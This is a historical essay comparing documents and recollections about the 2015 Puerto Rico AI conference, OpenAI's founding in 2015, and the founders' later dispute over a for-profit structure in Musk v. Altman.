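The economist Robin Hanson attended the conference and took part in the panel on the economics of AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said in September 2019 that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later. He wasn't talking about the conference, and his view in 2019 is weak evidence of what he thought in 2015. Still, he is one participant who might have described the weekend with less excitement.

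The enthusiastic accounts come from people who organised the conference or whose institutions gained from it. FLI got its grant programme, and MIRI received $300,000 from that programme. Soares published his account the day before MIRI began its summer fundraiser, when it was useful to tell donors that the field had reached a turning point. These interests don't make his account false. He was writing only six months later, and he remembered being surprised by the agreement, whereas hindsight bias would have led him to remember expecting it. But less impressed participants had no such reason to publish their accounts, and FLI's confidentiality rule made it awkward to describe other people's disagreements in public.

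### Was it the birthplace of a field?

Soares predicted in the same post that "years down the line" some people would look back on the conference as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment, though he didn't call it that himself. He then thanked MIRI's long-time supporters and traced much of the momentum to earlier summits, blogs and research.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, now states that the conference "is sometimes described as" the birthplace of the field, and puts Soares's words in quotation marks. His prediction has come true, at least in the sense that people repeat it. Readers who see the phrase there will probably think people reached that judgement after seeing what followed, but it was a guess Soares made in July 2015.

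The Future of Humanity Institute was more modest in its earlier account. It hoped the conference would "mark a noticeable step" towards a better future, and was pleased that ideas it had long promoted were getting more attention from AI researchers.

The conference documents also refer to a predecessor, a panel on the long-term future of AI held in 2008 and 2009 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Horvitz and Selman chaired the panel, and both later joined the organising committee for Puerto Rico. The letter that people signed in January 2015 cites the panel as an earlier response to the same concerns and doesn't claim to be starting anything. Russell and colleagues call their paper "a natural continuation" of such efforts.

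Some of the signs of change that Soares listed can't have resulted from the conference. One was AAAI's first workshop on safety and ethics, where he gave a talk. This was apparently the workshop that Conn dates to January 2015, the same month as the Puerto Rico conference, so AAAI must have planned it earlier. The conference seems to have sped up a change that was already under way. Its clearest contribution was Musk's money, which paid for research in dozens of places.

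Yudkowsky remembers the period as a lost opportunity. About six years after OpenAI's launch, he wrote on Twitter that the launch had ruined humanity's chances of survival and destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation". In a LessWrong discussion of his remarks, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, one commenter asked what kind of cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have "trashed". A reply said that OpenAI had intensified an arms race, but gave no example of cooperation from before the launch. Another commenter doubted that the prospects for cooperation would have been good even without OpenAI.

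Yudkowsky returned to the subject after ChatGPT appeared. Quotewise, a quotation website, quotes him recalling "a conference one time" about the looming risk of AI disaster and saying that it led to OpenAI, which he called "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". The passage has several cuts and doesn't name the conference, but he mentions 2015, so he probably means the one in Puerto Rico.

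The 2015 accounts support part of what Yudkowsky remembers. Soares also wrote of "a shared desire to work together", and Musk, Yudkowsky, Ilya Sutskever and DeepMind's three founders all signed the letter. But their agreement was about research topics, and the letter contains no promise that companies would share information, slow down or avoid competing with one another. If participants discussed these things, they did so in conversations with no public record. Yudkowsky may have heard some of those conversations. He may also remember the mood as more promising than it was because of what he believes happened next.

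His later remark leaves out the letter, which he signed, and the grants, some of which went to his own institute. He may not think either made any difference. As a causal claim, the remark is also hard to reconcile with Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because of an insult from Page. Of the four people who led OpenAI when it launched that December, Musk and Sutskever had been in San Juan. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman do not appear on the participant list or in the photograph.

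## Who founded OpenAI, when, and for what reasons?

On 25 May 2015, less than five months after the Puerto Rico conference, Altman sent Musk the earliest publicly released email about what became OpenAI. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator (YC), the start-up investor he ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI".

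*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, contains the text of this email and many others from that year. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the trial exhibits. Together they give a fairly full sequence of events.

| Date in 2015 | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| 25 May | Altman proposes the lab, and Musk replies "Probably worth a conversation" |
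| 24 June | Altman sends a five-part plan, and Musk replies "Agree on all" |
| October | They discuss money and a safety board, and Musk calls governance "critical" |
| 20 November | Altman describes a non-profit called YC AI, and Musk doubts the structure |
| 22 November | Brockman sends Musk a draft announcement and asks for ideas for a name |
| 8 December | OpenAI files its articles of incorporation as a non-profit, and Musk and Altman trade drafts of the announcement's opening |
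| 11 December | Altman tells Musk that Sutskever has "just" given his word, and OpenAI announces its existence |

The five parts of the June plan were a mission, a starting team of seven to ten people, a governing group of five, a role for Musk and a letter about regulation. Altman wanted himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz to govern the lab. In October he still hoped to have Gates "locked down next week", but only Altman and Musk became co-chairs.

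The dinner at which OpenAI supposedly began is not in the table, because none of these emails mentions it.

### Who had the idea?

Musk testified on 28 April 2026, "I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people" (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026, *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*). The emails count against his claim that he came up with the idea, because in them Altman proposes the lab and Musk replies as if to someone else's suggestion.

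The emails don't quite refute Musk's claim that the lab was his idea, because the two men had already been talking. In his June email, Altman refers to the regulation letter as something Musk knew about, and Musk testified that he discussed AI safety at many dinners in 2015, some of them with Altman. Musk could have suggested a lab at one of those dinners. But then it would have been odd for Altman to present the idea in May without mentioning that Musk had thought of it.

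Brockman's 2016 blog post *My path to OpenAI* gives Altman's claim some support. Before leaving Stripe, the payments company, Brockman asked Altman for career advice and said he was interested in AI. Altman replied that "we've been thinking about spinning up an AI lab through YC". This conversation took place before Altman got back in touch in June, so Altman was discussing a YC lab with other people at about the time he first wrote to Musk.

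Brockman told the story again in court in May 2026. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026) reports that Brockman said he was thinking about "doing an AI thing" and Altman said he was too. This version no longer mentions YC or any plan of Altman's. Brockman may simply have shortened a familiar story for the jury.

Musk also testified that he would have created a non-profit, open-source foundation with or without Altman and Brockman. No document could confirm or contradict this claim, since it is about something that didn't happen.

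### The dinner

Brockman's 2016 post has the fullest early account of the dinner. In June, Altman told him on a call that the purpose of the lab was "to build safe human-level AI". About a month later, Altman arranged a dinner in Menlo Park, where the guests discussed how far off human-level AI was and what kind of organisation could make it beneficial. They concluded that starting a lab with the best researchers was "not obviously impossible". Altman drove Brockman back to San Francisco, and Brockman offered to work on the project full-time.

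This account suggests that the dinner took place in July. In a later post, "#define CTO OpenAI", Brockman put it in August 2015. Both can be right if the call came at the end of June. A calendar entry would settle the question.

Sutskever soon forgot where they had eaten. When Haikara interviewed him for the University of Toronto in *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, while he was OpenAI's research director, he could say only that the restaurant was somewhere on Sand Hill Road. Years later, the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* asked Altman about "this famous dinner with Elon Musk at the Rosewood", a hotel on that road. The location is probably correct, but by 2025 interviewers were supplying it to the participants, so if Altman names the Rosewood in future, he may be repeating what journalists have told him.

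Later accounts of the evening name fewer guests. In 2016 Brockman wrote that he, Altman, Musk, Sutskever and the researchers Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah were "on the list", along with a few others. That doesn't prove they all came, though Musk and Sutskever did, because Brockman first met them that evening. In a later post he named only the four men who went on to lead OpenAI and mentioned "a handful of others". Haikara names the same four. Neither of these later accounts is false, but someone who read only those two would picture a meeting of founders rather than a wider discussion among people who mostly didn't join OpenAI at its launch.

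Haikara also wrote that the idea for OpenAI "first emerged" at the dinner, which the emails contradict. By then Altman had chosen a mission, offered a building in Mountain View and suggested how to pay the researchers. Brockman remembered the guests realizing that the lab had to be a nonprofit, but Altman had proposed "some sort of nonprofit" in May. Guests who first heard the plan at the dinner could sincerely remember it as starting that evening.

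Altman doubts that the dinner was so important. He told Stratechery that one moment "gets mythologized forever", and that there were many dinners that summer, including many with Musk. The emails neither confirm nor contradict this. If he is right, the dinner may be another "repisodic" memory, standing in for all the others.

The emphasis of Brockman's recollections of Musk that night has changed. In 2016, he wrote that he was struck by how inquisitive Musk was and how carefully he listened to others. In court, he said Musk had arrived an hour late. Both accounts include the ride home with Altman, and both descriptions of Musk could easily be true. But Musk was OpenAI's co-chair when Brockman published the first, and was suing Brockman at the time of the second.

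### Who chose the name?

Musk gave two accounts on the same day of how OpenAI got its name. He first told the court that the name resulted from discussions with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. They had "bounced around a few different names", he said, and OpenAI was the one he thought made sense. He later claimed to have come up with the name.

The documents fit the earlier answer better. On 20 November 2015 Altman was still calling the lab YC AI. Two days later Brockman wrote that he, Altman and Sutskever were thinking about new names. In another email that month, according to The Verge, Musk proposed "Freemind", as a contrast to DeepMind. Altman suggested "Axon" or something related to Alan Turing. Musk liked the Turing idea as long as the name didn't sound ominous or remind people of the Turing test, which he thought would suggest replacing humans. By 8 December the name was OpenAI. None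 of the published emails shows who thought of it. It may have been Musk, but his first proposal was "Freemind".

An entrepreneur called Guy Ravine was already using the name. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that he had bought the web address open.ai in March 2015, two months before Altman's first email. Ravine applied for the trademark the day after OpenAI launched. He also claimed to have had the idea for OpenAI in 2014 and accused Altman and the other founders of stealing it, Courthouse News reported.

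Reuters (2025) reported that OpenAI's founders had offered to buy the address from Ravine in 2015, and that OpenAI won the trademark case ten years later. The offer shows that they knew about the address, but not that they took the name from him, because they would have wanted the address however they had arrived at the name. The purchase in March is good evidence that Ravine had the name first, but not much evidence about whether he had a similar plan.

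The founders also disagree about what the name meant. Musk testified that "open" stood for open source, meaning software published for anyone to use and modify. But on 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, he had replied "Yup" five minutes after Sutskever wrote to him that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science".

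This is a serious problem for Musk's testimony, though "Yup" is weak evidence of what he had understood in November or December. Sutskever was responding to criticism that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build a dangerous AI, so he may have been refining the meaning rather than describing what they had agreed. When Musk proposed the name "Freemind", he said it conveyed "digital intelligence that will be freely available to all", which could fit either meaning.

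OpenAI hasn't been consistent either. During the trial, its lawyers suggested that the name did not refer to open source. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had also heard the case against Ravine, told them, "Do not take inconsistent positions in front of me," and warned them to check what OpenAI had argued elsewhere about the name's origin.

### Who recruited Sutskever?

Sutskever was the most valuable recruit, because he had helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that convinced many researchers that neural networks worked. Musk called himself "instrumental" in recruiting him. Altman told Bloomberg in 2025 that he had "stalked" Sutskever at a conference, caught him in a hallway and pitched the idea, and that they agreed to have dinner.

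*Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) places this encounter in 2014. The year seems to come from Altman's remark that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in every area) was far from mainstream "in 2014", when people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. The published emails suggest 2015, since Altman was still asking Musk in May of that year whether such a project was a good idea, but he could have begun approaching researchers earlier. The emails don't mention the hallway encounter, so they can't confirm the story or date it.

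They do show who was in touch with Sutskever at the end. On 11 December, two hours before the announcement, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits and was cornering them at a conference. Musk asked, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" and offered to phone anyone who was uncertain. Altman answered that Sutskever was committed and had just given his word.

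So Musk was relying on Altman to tell him whether Sutskever had agreed. That counts against any claim that Musk alone recruited him, but Musk could still have been "instrumental". He had been at the summer dinner, was providing much of the money and told Altman that recruitment was his top priority. He may also have persuaded Sutskever in calls that left no record.

Brockman wrote in "#define CTO OpenAI" that he and Altman "started rallying a team" but lacked a technical visionary. By 20 November Altman was planning to put Sutskever on the board, and two days later Sutskever was helping to choose the name. He must have been deeply involved for weeks before he committed.

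Sutskever has said little about who persuaded him. He told Haikara that leaving Google was "an extremely difficult decision", because he was happy there and staying carried no risk. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), the interviewer said he believed Musk had recruited Sutskever, and Sutskever didn't correct him. But the remark was part of a long question about profit and ethics, and Sutskever also didn't correct the interviewer's claim that Musk had given OpenAI $100 million, when the true figure was about $38 million. His silence is therefore almost no evidence of who recruited him.

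His texts to Brockman, which the court saw in 2026, show that Musk's involvement worried him as well. He wrote that if Musk spent half a day a week with them, the work could become very stressful, and that it would be hard to stop because Musk would be "bankrolling it".

### What part was Y Combinator to play?

Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI "started off as one of six YC research projects". Brockman testified that it was initially going to be YC's research arm, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

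According to the documents, this was indeed the plan until the last few weeks. Altman first proposed a YC project, and the June plan would have paid researchers partly in YC equity. In November, Brockman was sending recruits a "YCR offer letter", for Y Combinator Research, with a salary of $175,000 and 0.25% of each group of start-ups YC funded while they worked there.

Musk objected on 20 November. He wanted the lab to be independent of YC but supported by it, "not what sounds like a subsidiary". Two days later he asked Brockman to make the draft announcement less "YC-centric". He got most of what he wanted. Brockman and Sutskever's announcement listed YC Research only as one of the donors.

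Altman's "started off" is therefore accurate about the plan but misleading about the organisation that launched in December. The separation wasn't complete, though, as Brockman was still describing the founding team's pay as a salary plus YC stock in February 2016. The emails don't show whether there were six projects.

In the same message of 20 November, Musk wrote that a standard company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better than Altman's structure. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange under the heading "OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which Elon questioned". *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that when lawyers asked Musk at the trial about his early emails on this subject, he complained that the questions were "designed to trick me".

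But Musk also wrote to Altman that month in favour of an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a tax-exempt charity. The Verge dates this email only to November. It mentions a "great call" with Brockman, and Brockman thanked Musk for a call on 22 November, so Musk probably wrote it after his message of the 20th. If so, his doubts lasted a few days. OpenAI's entry for November 2015 quotes only the doubts.

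### Safety, Google, openness or ambition?

Musk now traces OpenAI to his quarrel with Larry Page, while Altman says he wanted to do one of the most "exciting, interesting, impactful, positive things" anyone could do. The 2015 emails contain several motives, and the founders treated at least some of them as compatible.

Altman expressed fear of Google in his first email, and in his second he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He connected the two by proposing to use AI for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". If the danger is that one company will control a very powerful AI, then competing with Google is a safety measure. Musk made the same connection when he contrasted "Freemind" with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Many people in AI safety now believe that competition makes AI more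 dangerous, so a founder who says today that the motive was safety may mislead listeners about what that meant in 2015.

The documents also confirm that the founders planned safeguards. In October Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous. In November he wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent to release technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity".

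Openness was a weaker commitment than Musk's testimony suggests. In June, Altman expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed to the whole plan. In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for a magazine's fact-checker, saying that OpenAI would give away its research in the short term but might later hold back something dangerous. Musk approved it. Sutskever told Haikara much the same, so the founders didn't hide this from the public.

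Recruitment gets less attention in the recollections than in the emails. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". Sutskever told the others that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". When Stratechery's interviewer suggested that OpenAI had been a non-profit partly to compete with Google for recruits, Altman replied that the founders had chosen that structure because they expected to be a research lab with no product. That may well be true, but in May 2015 he had given a different reason, that the technology should belong to the world.

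Altman also testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). His emails don't show this hesitation. In May he thought he could get "many of the top ~50" researchers. But he was trying to persuade a billionaire, so he may have left out any doubts.

Ambition is a hard motive to check because few people admit to it in an email. Even Brockman and Sutskever, who worked with Altman every week, were unsure what motivated him. In September 2017 they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and asked how it connected to his political goals.

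### What counts as founding?

The date of OpenAI's founding depends on what "founding" means. OpenAI's own timeline dates its start to November 2015, when the lab did not legally exist and Altman was still describing a plan. Audioboom's summary of an interview with Keach Hagey, who published a biography of Altman in 2025, puts the founding in January 2016, in Brockman's apartment. That was presumably when and where the staff began working together. The summary lists Altman, Brockman and Sutskever as co-founders and describes Musk only as a backer.

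| Meaning of "founding" | Date | Whom the documents and early accounts favour |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing the lab | May 2015 | Altman |
| Committing to it full-time | Summer 2015 | Brockman |
| Making it independent of YC | November 2015 | Musk |
| Giving it scientific credibility | By December 2015 | Sutskever |
| Writing the announcement | November–December 2015 | Brockman, with an opening by Musk and Altman |
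| Providing most of the early money | From December 2015 | Musk |

Each of the four founders can sincerely believe that their own part was decisive, since people remember their own work best and each founder was absent for some of the others' work. Brockman testified that Altman was around much more often than Musk in the early days. Brockman was in a good position to notice that, but not to know what Musk was doing by phone.

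Some of their claims don't conflict. "OpenAI wouldn't exist without me" could be true of all four. Without Altman there might have been no proposal, without Musk too little money, without Sutskever too few researchers willing to join, and without Brockman nobody to organise them. "I came up with the idea" leaves less room for anyone else, and the emails undermine it more than any of the other claims.

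A document from the time can mislead even about funding, which looks like the easiest part to verify. While seeking donors, Brockman wrote to Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, "I'm personally donating $100,000". The announcement lists him among those "donating to support OpenAI". The Verge reported from the trial that he never gave the $100,000.

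## What did OpenAI's founders agree about profit, and when did Musk know?

By 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that donations, paid or pledged, would never cover the cost of building AGI. They discussed setting up a for-profit company, couldn't agree on who would control it, and carried on as a non-profit. Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, and four months later Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it.

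Both sides accept that outline. OpenAI says in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure would come next, and that the talks ended because the others refused to give him full control. Musk says that Altman and Brockman reassured him in late 2017 and early 2018 while secretly planning a for-profit company, and that he didn't discover the full extent of this until 2023. Judge Gonzalez Rogers summarised his case this way in the January 2026 ruling that sent it to trial (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw).

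Musk concedes part of OpenAI's account by testifying that he knew about the early discussions of a for-profit company, according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI* (2026). The dispute is mostly about what the founders told one another after those discussions failed, and how much Musk understood of what came next.

The closest thing to a written agreement about profit dates from OpenAI's founding, when the founders set it up so that it would not be "organized for the private gain of any person", according to the judge's order. The Verge's *We're still talking about whether Musk read the term sheet* reported that William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked Musk at the trial whether a lawyer had set terms for his donations. Musk said no, but recalled a line in the founding charter about nobody benefiting financially. He had the gist right, but a rule against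 private gain doesn't obviously forbid owning a for-profit company.

Musk testified before the trial that he had given his money on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and would stay a non-profit. Giving on those conditions might have created a charitable trust, meaning a gift that the recipient must use for a particular purpose. When the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, she wrote that whether he had created one "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The founding certificate doesn't settle whether open source was a condition, because it committed OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The judge's order quotes this phrase but omits "when applicable".

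Musk originally sued over an alleged founding agreement, but he dropped his last contract claim in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) told the court that he had "jettisoned" the claim because he had no facts to support it. According to the judge's order, he dropped it because she had told him to choose between it and another claim. OpenAI also accused Musk of "only evasion" under oath, but the public copy of its motion omits the testimony.

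### One call, four versions

In September 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever discussed the new company on a call, and somebody, probably Brockman, took notes. Musk's lawyers, the judge and OpenAI have all quoted Musk's side of this conversation.

| Version | What Musk wanted |
|---|---|
| Notes of the call | To "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is a "B-corp or C-corp or something" |
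| Musk's court filing | For OpenAI to remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" |
| Judge's order, 15 January 2026 | For OpenAI to remain a "philanthropic endeavor" |
| OpenAI's comment, 16 January 2026 | For the non-profit to continue to exist "in some form" |

A "B-corp" is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose. A "C-corp" is an ordinary company. In the notes, Musk wants to move from a non-profit to one of these, but in his lawyers' version he wants OpenAI to *remain* what it was. The lawyers left out the kind of company he had in mind, which turned a plan for a for-profit into a defence of the non-profit. The judge's wording is close to the lawyers' but omits "essentially".

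OpenAI was selective too. It commented that Musk said "only" that the non-profit should continue in some form. But in the notes he also said he "would not shut down the non-profit" and called it "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground. So he was keen on a for-profit company but also wanted to keep the charity. OpenAI did print the longer passage above its comment, so readers can check it.

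### Who would control the company?

At the end of the call, Musk promised to work out the "whole B-corp thing" the next day. According to OpenAI's timeline, he created a public benefit corporation that month, called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., and demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive.

Musk acknowledged in testimony reported by Ortutay that he had at first sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, but said new shareholders would have diluted this control later. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The two men agree that Musk sought control and said he would eventually give it up, but disagree about how far his assurance could be trusted.

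OpenAI also says in its post that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars and thought he needed and deserved a majority of the shares. OpenAI published this account more than eight years later, during its lawsuit with Musk. Brockman wrote in his notes from November 2017 that Musk was "not going to give up on mars", which slightly supports the account.

On 20 September 2017 Musk ended the talks by email. He told the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they made "a firm commitment to stay". He called this "the final straw". He later used the same phrase about Larry Page's insult, so it may be a habit of speech rather than a reliable sign of a turning point.

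Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman wrote to Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and was his contact with OpenAI, that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Neither man literally promised anything about the future, but Musk had just asked for a commitment and could reasonably have taken their warm replies as one. In its post, OpenAI says the negotiations failed because the others wouldn't give Musk absolute control, and its account of how they ended leaves out his ultimatum.

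### Brockman's journal

Brockman recorded his thoughts in private notes, which OpenAI calls a journal and Musk calls a diary. Musk's lawyers obtained them through the lawsuit. They are better evidence of what a founder was thinking in 2017 than anything the founders say now, because Brockman wrote them at the time and apparently for himself.

The entry for 6 November 2017, which has caused the most argument, begins with a discussion among Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Altman said he mainly wanted the other two to be motivated, and if the non-profit wouldn't make them happy, "let's figure out the b-corp". Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could be content with the non-profit. Sutskever and Brockman then had breakfast, and Brockman wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp".

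The passage that Musk's lawyers made famous comes further down. Brockman wrote that he or they (the sentence has no subject) "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". On its own, the passage reads like a confession. Fortune (2026) strengthened that impression by inserting "[He]" before "cannot say" and saying that Brockman wrote the passage after he and Altman had assured Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would stay a non-profit.

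In the fuller text, Brockman immediately adds that they should instead tell Musk that "right now we have these concerns" and want to see how fundraising goes. His notes on the meeting with Musk come later in the entry, so he was probably deciding before the meeting not to make a promise they might break. In another note, apparently about the same meeting, he wrote that they told Musk "we wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there".

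The fuller text still doesn't clear him. What they told Musk was true but left out the conclusion they had reached at breakfast. Brockman wrote that if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit, Musk would be right to say that "we weren't honest with him in the end", because they had still wanted a for-profit, "just without him". Musk's filing cut the last three words, which are a reminder that the founders had been planning a for-profit company *with* him.

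After the meeting, Brockman added that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". As written, this is a moral judgement of something they hadn't done, though Musk's side quotes it as an admission of a plan. The remarks became much more awkward after 2019, when OpenAI moved nearly all of its intellectual property and all of its employees into the for-profit company.

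OpenAI, speaking for Brockman as well, says the entry records people changing their minds and weighing their options. It points out that the entry ends up ranking a B-corp with suitable controls first, a well-funded non-profit second, and quitting to start something else third. It also says that Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the non-profit on particular terms, including two more board seats for him and a promise not to leave for some time. On this account, the "lie" would have been to accept those terms and then convert anyway, and Brockman and Sutskever never accepted them.

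Parts of the entry also record what other people said, and OpenAI coloured Musk's words purple to make this clear. Without the colours, it would be hard to tell, for instance, whether Musk or Brockman thought that "one of the two of us is not based in reality". But the most damaging lines refer to Musk as "him", so they can't be Musk's words.

The entry shows shifting views, which make it unlikely that Brockman had a settled plan to deceive Musk. It is harder to accept OpenAI's further claim that the preference for a for-profit "was not a secret" and that Musk and his key staff knew of it. Musk certainly knew in September, but Brockman's worry in November was about *still* wanting a for-profit, and he wouldn't have expected Musk to complain of dishonesty if he had thought Musk knew. The judge wrote only that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, which was enough for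 a trial.

### The term sheet

Altman sent Musk a *term sheet*, a summary of the main terms of a proposed investment, for OpenAI LP. The date matters because it shows when Musk had the plan. Reuters gave it as 31 August 2017 but evidently got the year wrong. The judge's order gives 31 August 2018 and cites the exhibit. Lopatto and Lawler also reported 2018 from the courtroom, and OpenAI wrote in its own motion that it decided to create the subsidiary that year.

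Dating the term sheet to August 2017 instead of August 2018 makes Musk's story look better than it should. He told the court that Altman and others had reassured him that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. The emails of September 2017 came eleven months before the term sheet, but with the wrong year they look like such reassurances, sent three weeks after he saw the plan. The last documented reassurance in the judge's order, from January 2018, also predates the term sheet. In it, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a non-profit because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground", much as Musk had said on the call.

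The order is also inconsistent about when Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow." It describes the proposal in a section about 2017, but later dates the same exhibit to February 2018.

Musk didn't reply to the term sheet, which is about four pages long. Asked about it at the trial, he said, "I didn't read the fine print, just the headline." Savitt then brought up Musk's deposition, the testimony he had given under oath before the trial. Lopatto and Lawler reported that Musk had said several times in the deposition that he didn't think he had read the document or looked closely at it. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Savitt suggested that the two accounts differed.

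Musk's two accounts differ, but less than Savitt implied. A person who glanced at a heading could truthfully say that he hadn't looked closely. Musk may also have remembered or inferred more after lawyers showed him the document again. If he changed his account to help his case, the change was a poor choice, because "just the headline" concedes that he saw what the document was about, whereas "I don't think I read it" left open the possibility that he knew nothing.

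At least one person close to Musk read it. Lopatto (2026), reporting from the trial, quotes an email in which Musk's aide Jared Birchall told Zilis that it was a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure", which he found hard to reconcile with a "noble cause for humanity". Birchall had understood the main point, but his email doesn't show that he told Musk.

### Musk's three phases

Musk told the jury that his view of his co-founders had gone through three phases. He was excited at first, then lost confidence in them, and in late 2022 thought, "wait a second, these guys are betraying their promise." The late 2022 date mattered because his fraud claim had a three-year limit and he sued in August 2024. The judge had explained that the claim would be too late if he had discovered the alleged fraud, or should have discovered it, before August 2021.

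Musk's earlier testimony fits the second phase. In his deposition he said that he "started to suspect that he was being swindled" in 2017, and he stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million. The judge accepted that this testimony didn't prove he knew he couldn't rely on Altman and Brockman. He kept paying for OpenAI's offices until 14 September 2020, which his side presented as evidence that he still trusted them. Ortutay's report dates all of his roughly $38 million to between December 2015 and May 2017, which excludes the later office payments this argument relies on.

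Musk's Twitter post of 24 September 2020 is harder to explain. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that Microsoft would have an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. Musk wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, had Musk confirm his earlier testimony that he was "literal" and "said what he meant", then showed him the post. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk answered that he had meant it when he wrote it, but that Altman later reassured him that OpenAI was still true to its mission and free to release its technology.

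This is possible, since people change their minds when a former colleague reassures them. A message from Altman dated after 24 September 2020 would support it. Notes of a Microsoft meeting in October 2020, mentioned in the judge's order, count slightly against it. They record Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, saying that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". So Microsoft's leaders were still taking his objection seriously some weeks later, though Altman could have reassured him after that.

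Much depends on what Musk is supposed to have known.

| What Musk could have known | Earliest evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| His co-founders wanted a for-profit company | Notes of the call in which he discussed it with them | September 2017 |
| OpenAI had drafted terms for investors | Altman's email with the term sheet | 31 August 2018 |
| A for-profit company existed | His own message to Altman | 11 March 2019 |
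| Microsoft had a great deal of influence | His post | 24 September 2020 |
| How high the limit on profits was, and how much had left the non-profit | None that Altman told him, according to the judge | Unknown |

In the 2019 message, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm of OpenAI". OpenAI's lawyers presented this in their motion as his reply to a draft press release. According to the judge's order, Altman sent the draft on 6 March and Musk didn't reply to it, but wrote five days later in response to press coverage. The lawyers made Musk look more attentive to Altman's email than he was, but he knew about the for-profit company either way.

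Musk's best argument concerns the last row of the table. He testified that he hadn't objected to the investments of 2019 and 2021 because OpenAI had limited how much investors could earn, and that a charity can have such limits unless they are absurdly high. OpenAI's limit was "north of $250 billion". If this is what he means by betrayal, he could have known for years that OpenAI had a for-profit arm and still have been surprised in 2022.

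Musk now believes that his partners were swindling him, so hindsight bias alone would probably have led him to remember seeing it coming. Instead, he says he became certain two years after his most damning post. His lawsuit depended on the later date. The date may also reflect how he now sees a long, uneven loss of trust, having had to sort it into phases for a jury.

### Altman and Brockman under the same scrutiny

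Altman testified that his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company when he died. He recalled Musk saying "something like" he hadn't thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman marked this as a paraphrase, and in his version Musk was thinking aloud. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported more firmly that Musk wanted control to pass to his children. Four months before the testimony, OpenAI's post had described Musk "talking about his children controlling AGI". The passages from 2017 that OpenAI published with the post don't include the remark, so the details depend on memory.

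Altman also said that Musk "did try to kill" OpenAI, as quoted in OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He cited Musk's launch of xAI, his attempts to hire OpenAI's staff, and what Altman called business interference. For the years after 2023, this is an opinion about Musk's motives. It doesn't fit the first years after Musk left the board, when he was paying OpenAI's rent. OpenAI wrote in its own post that the split seemed amicable for a time, and Altman told the jury that he was still grateful to Musk.

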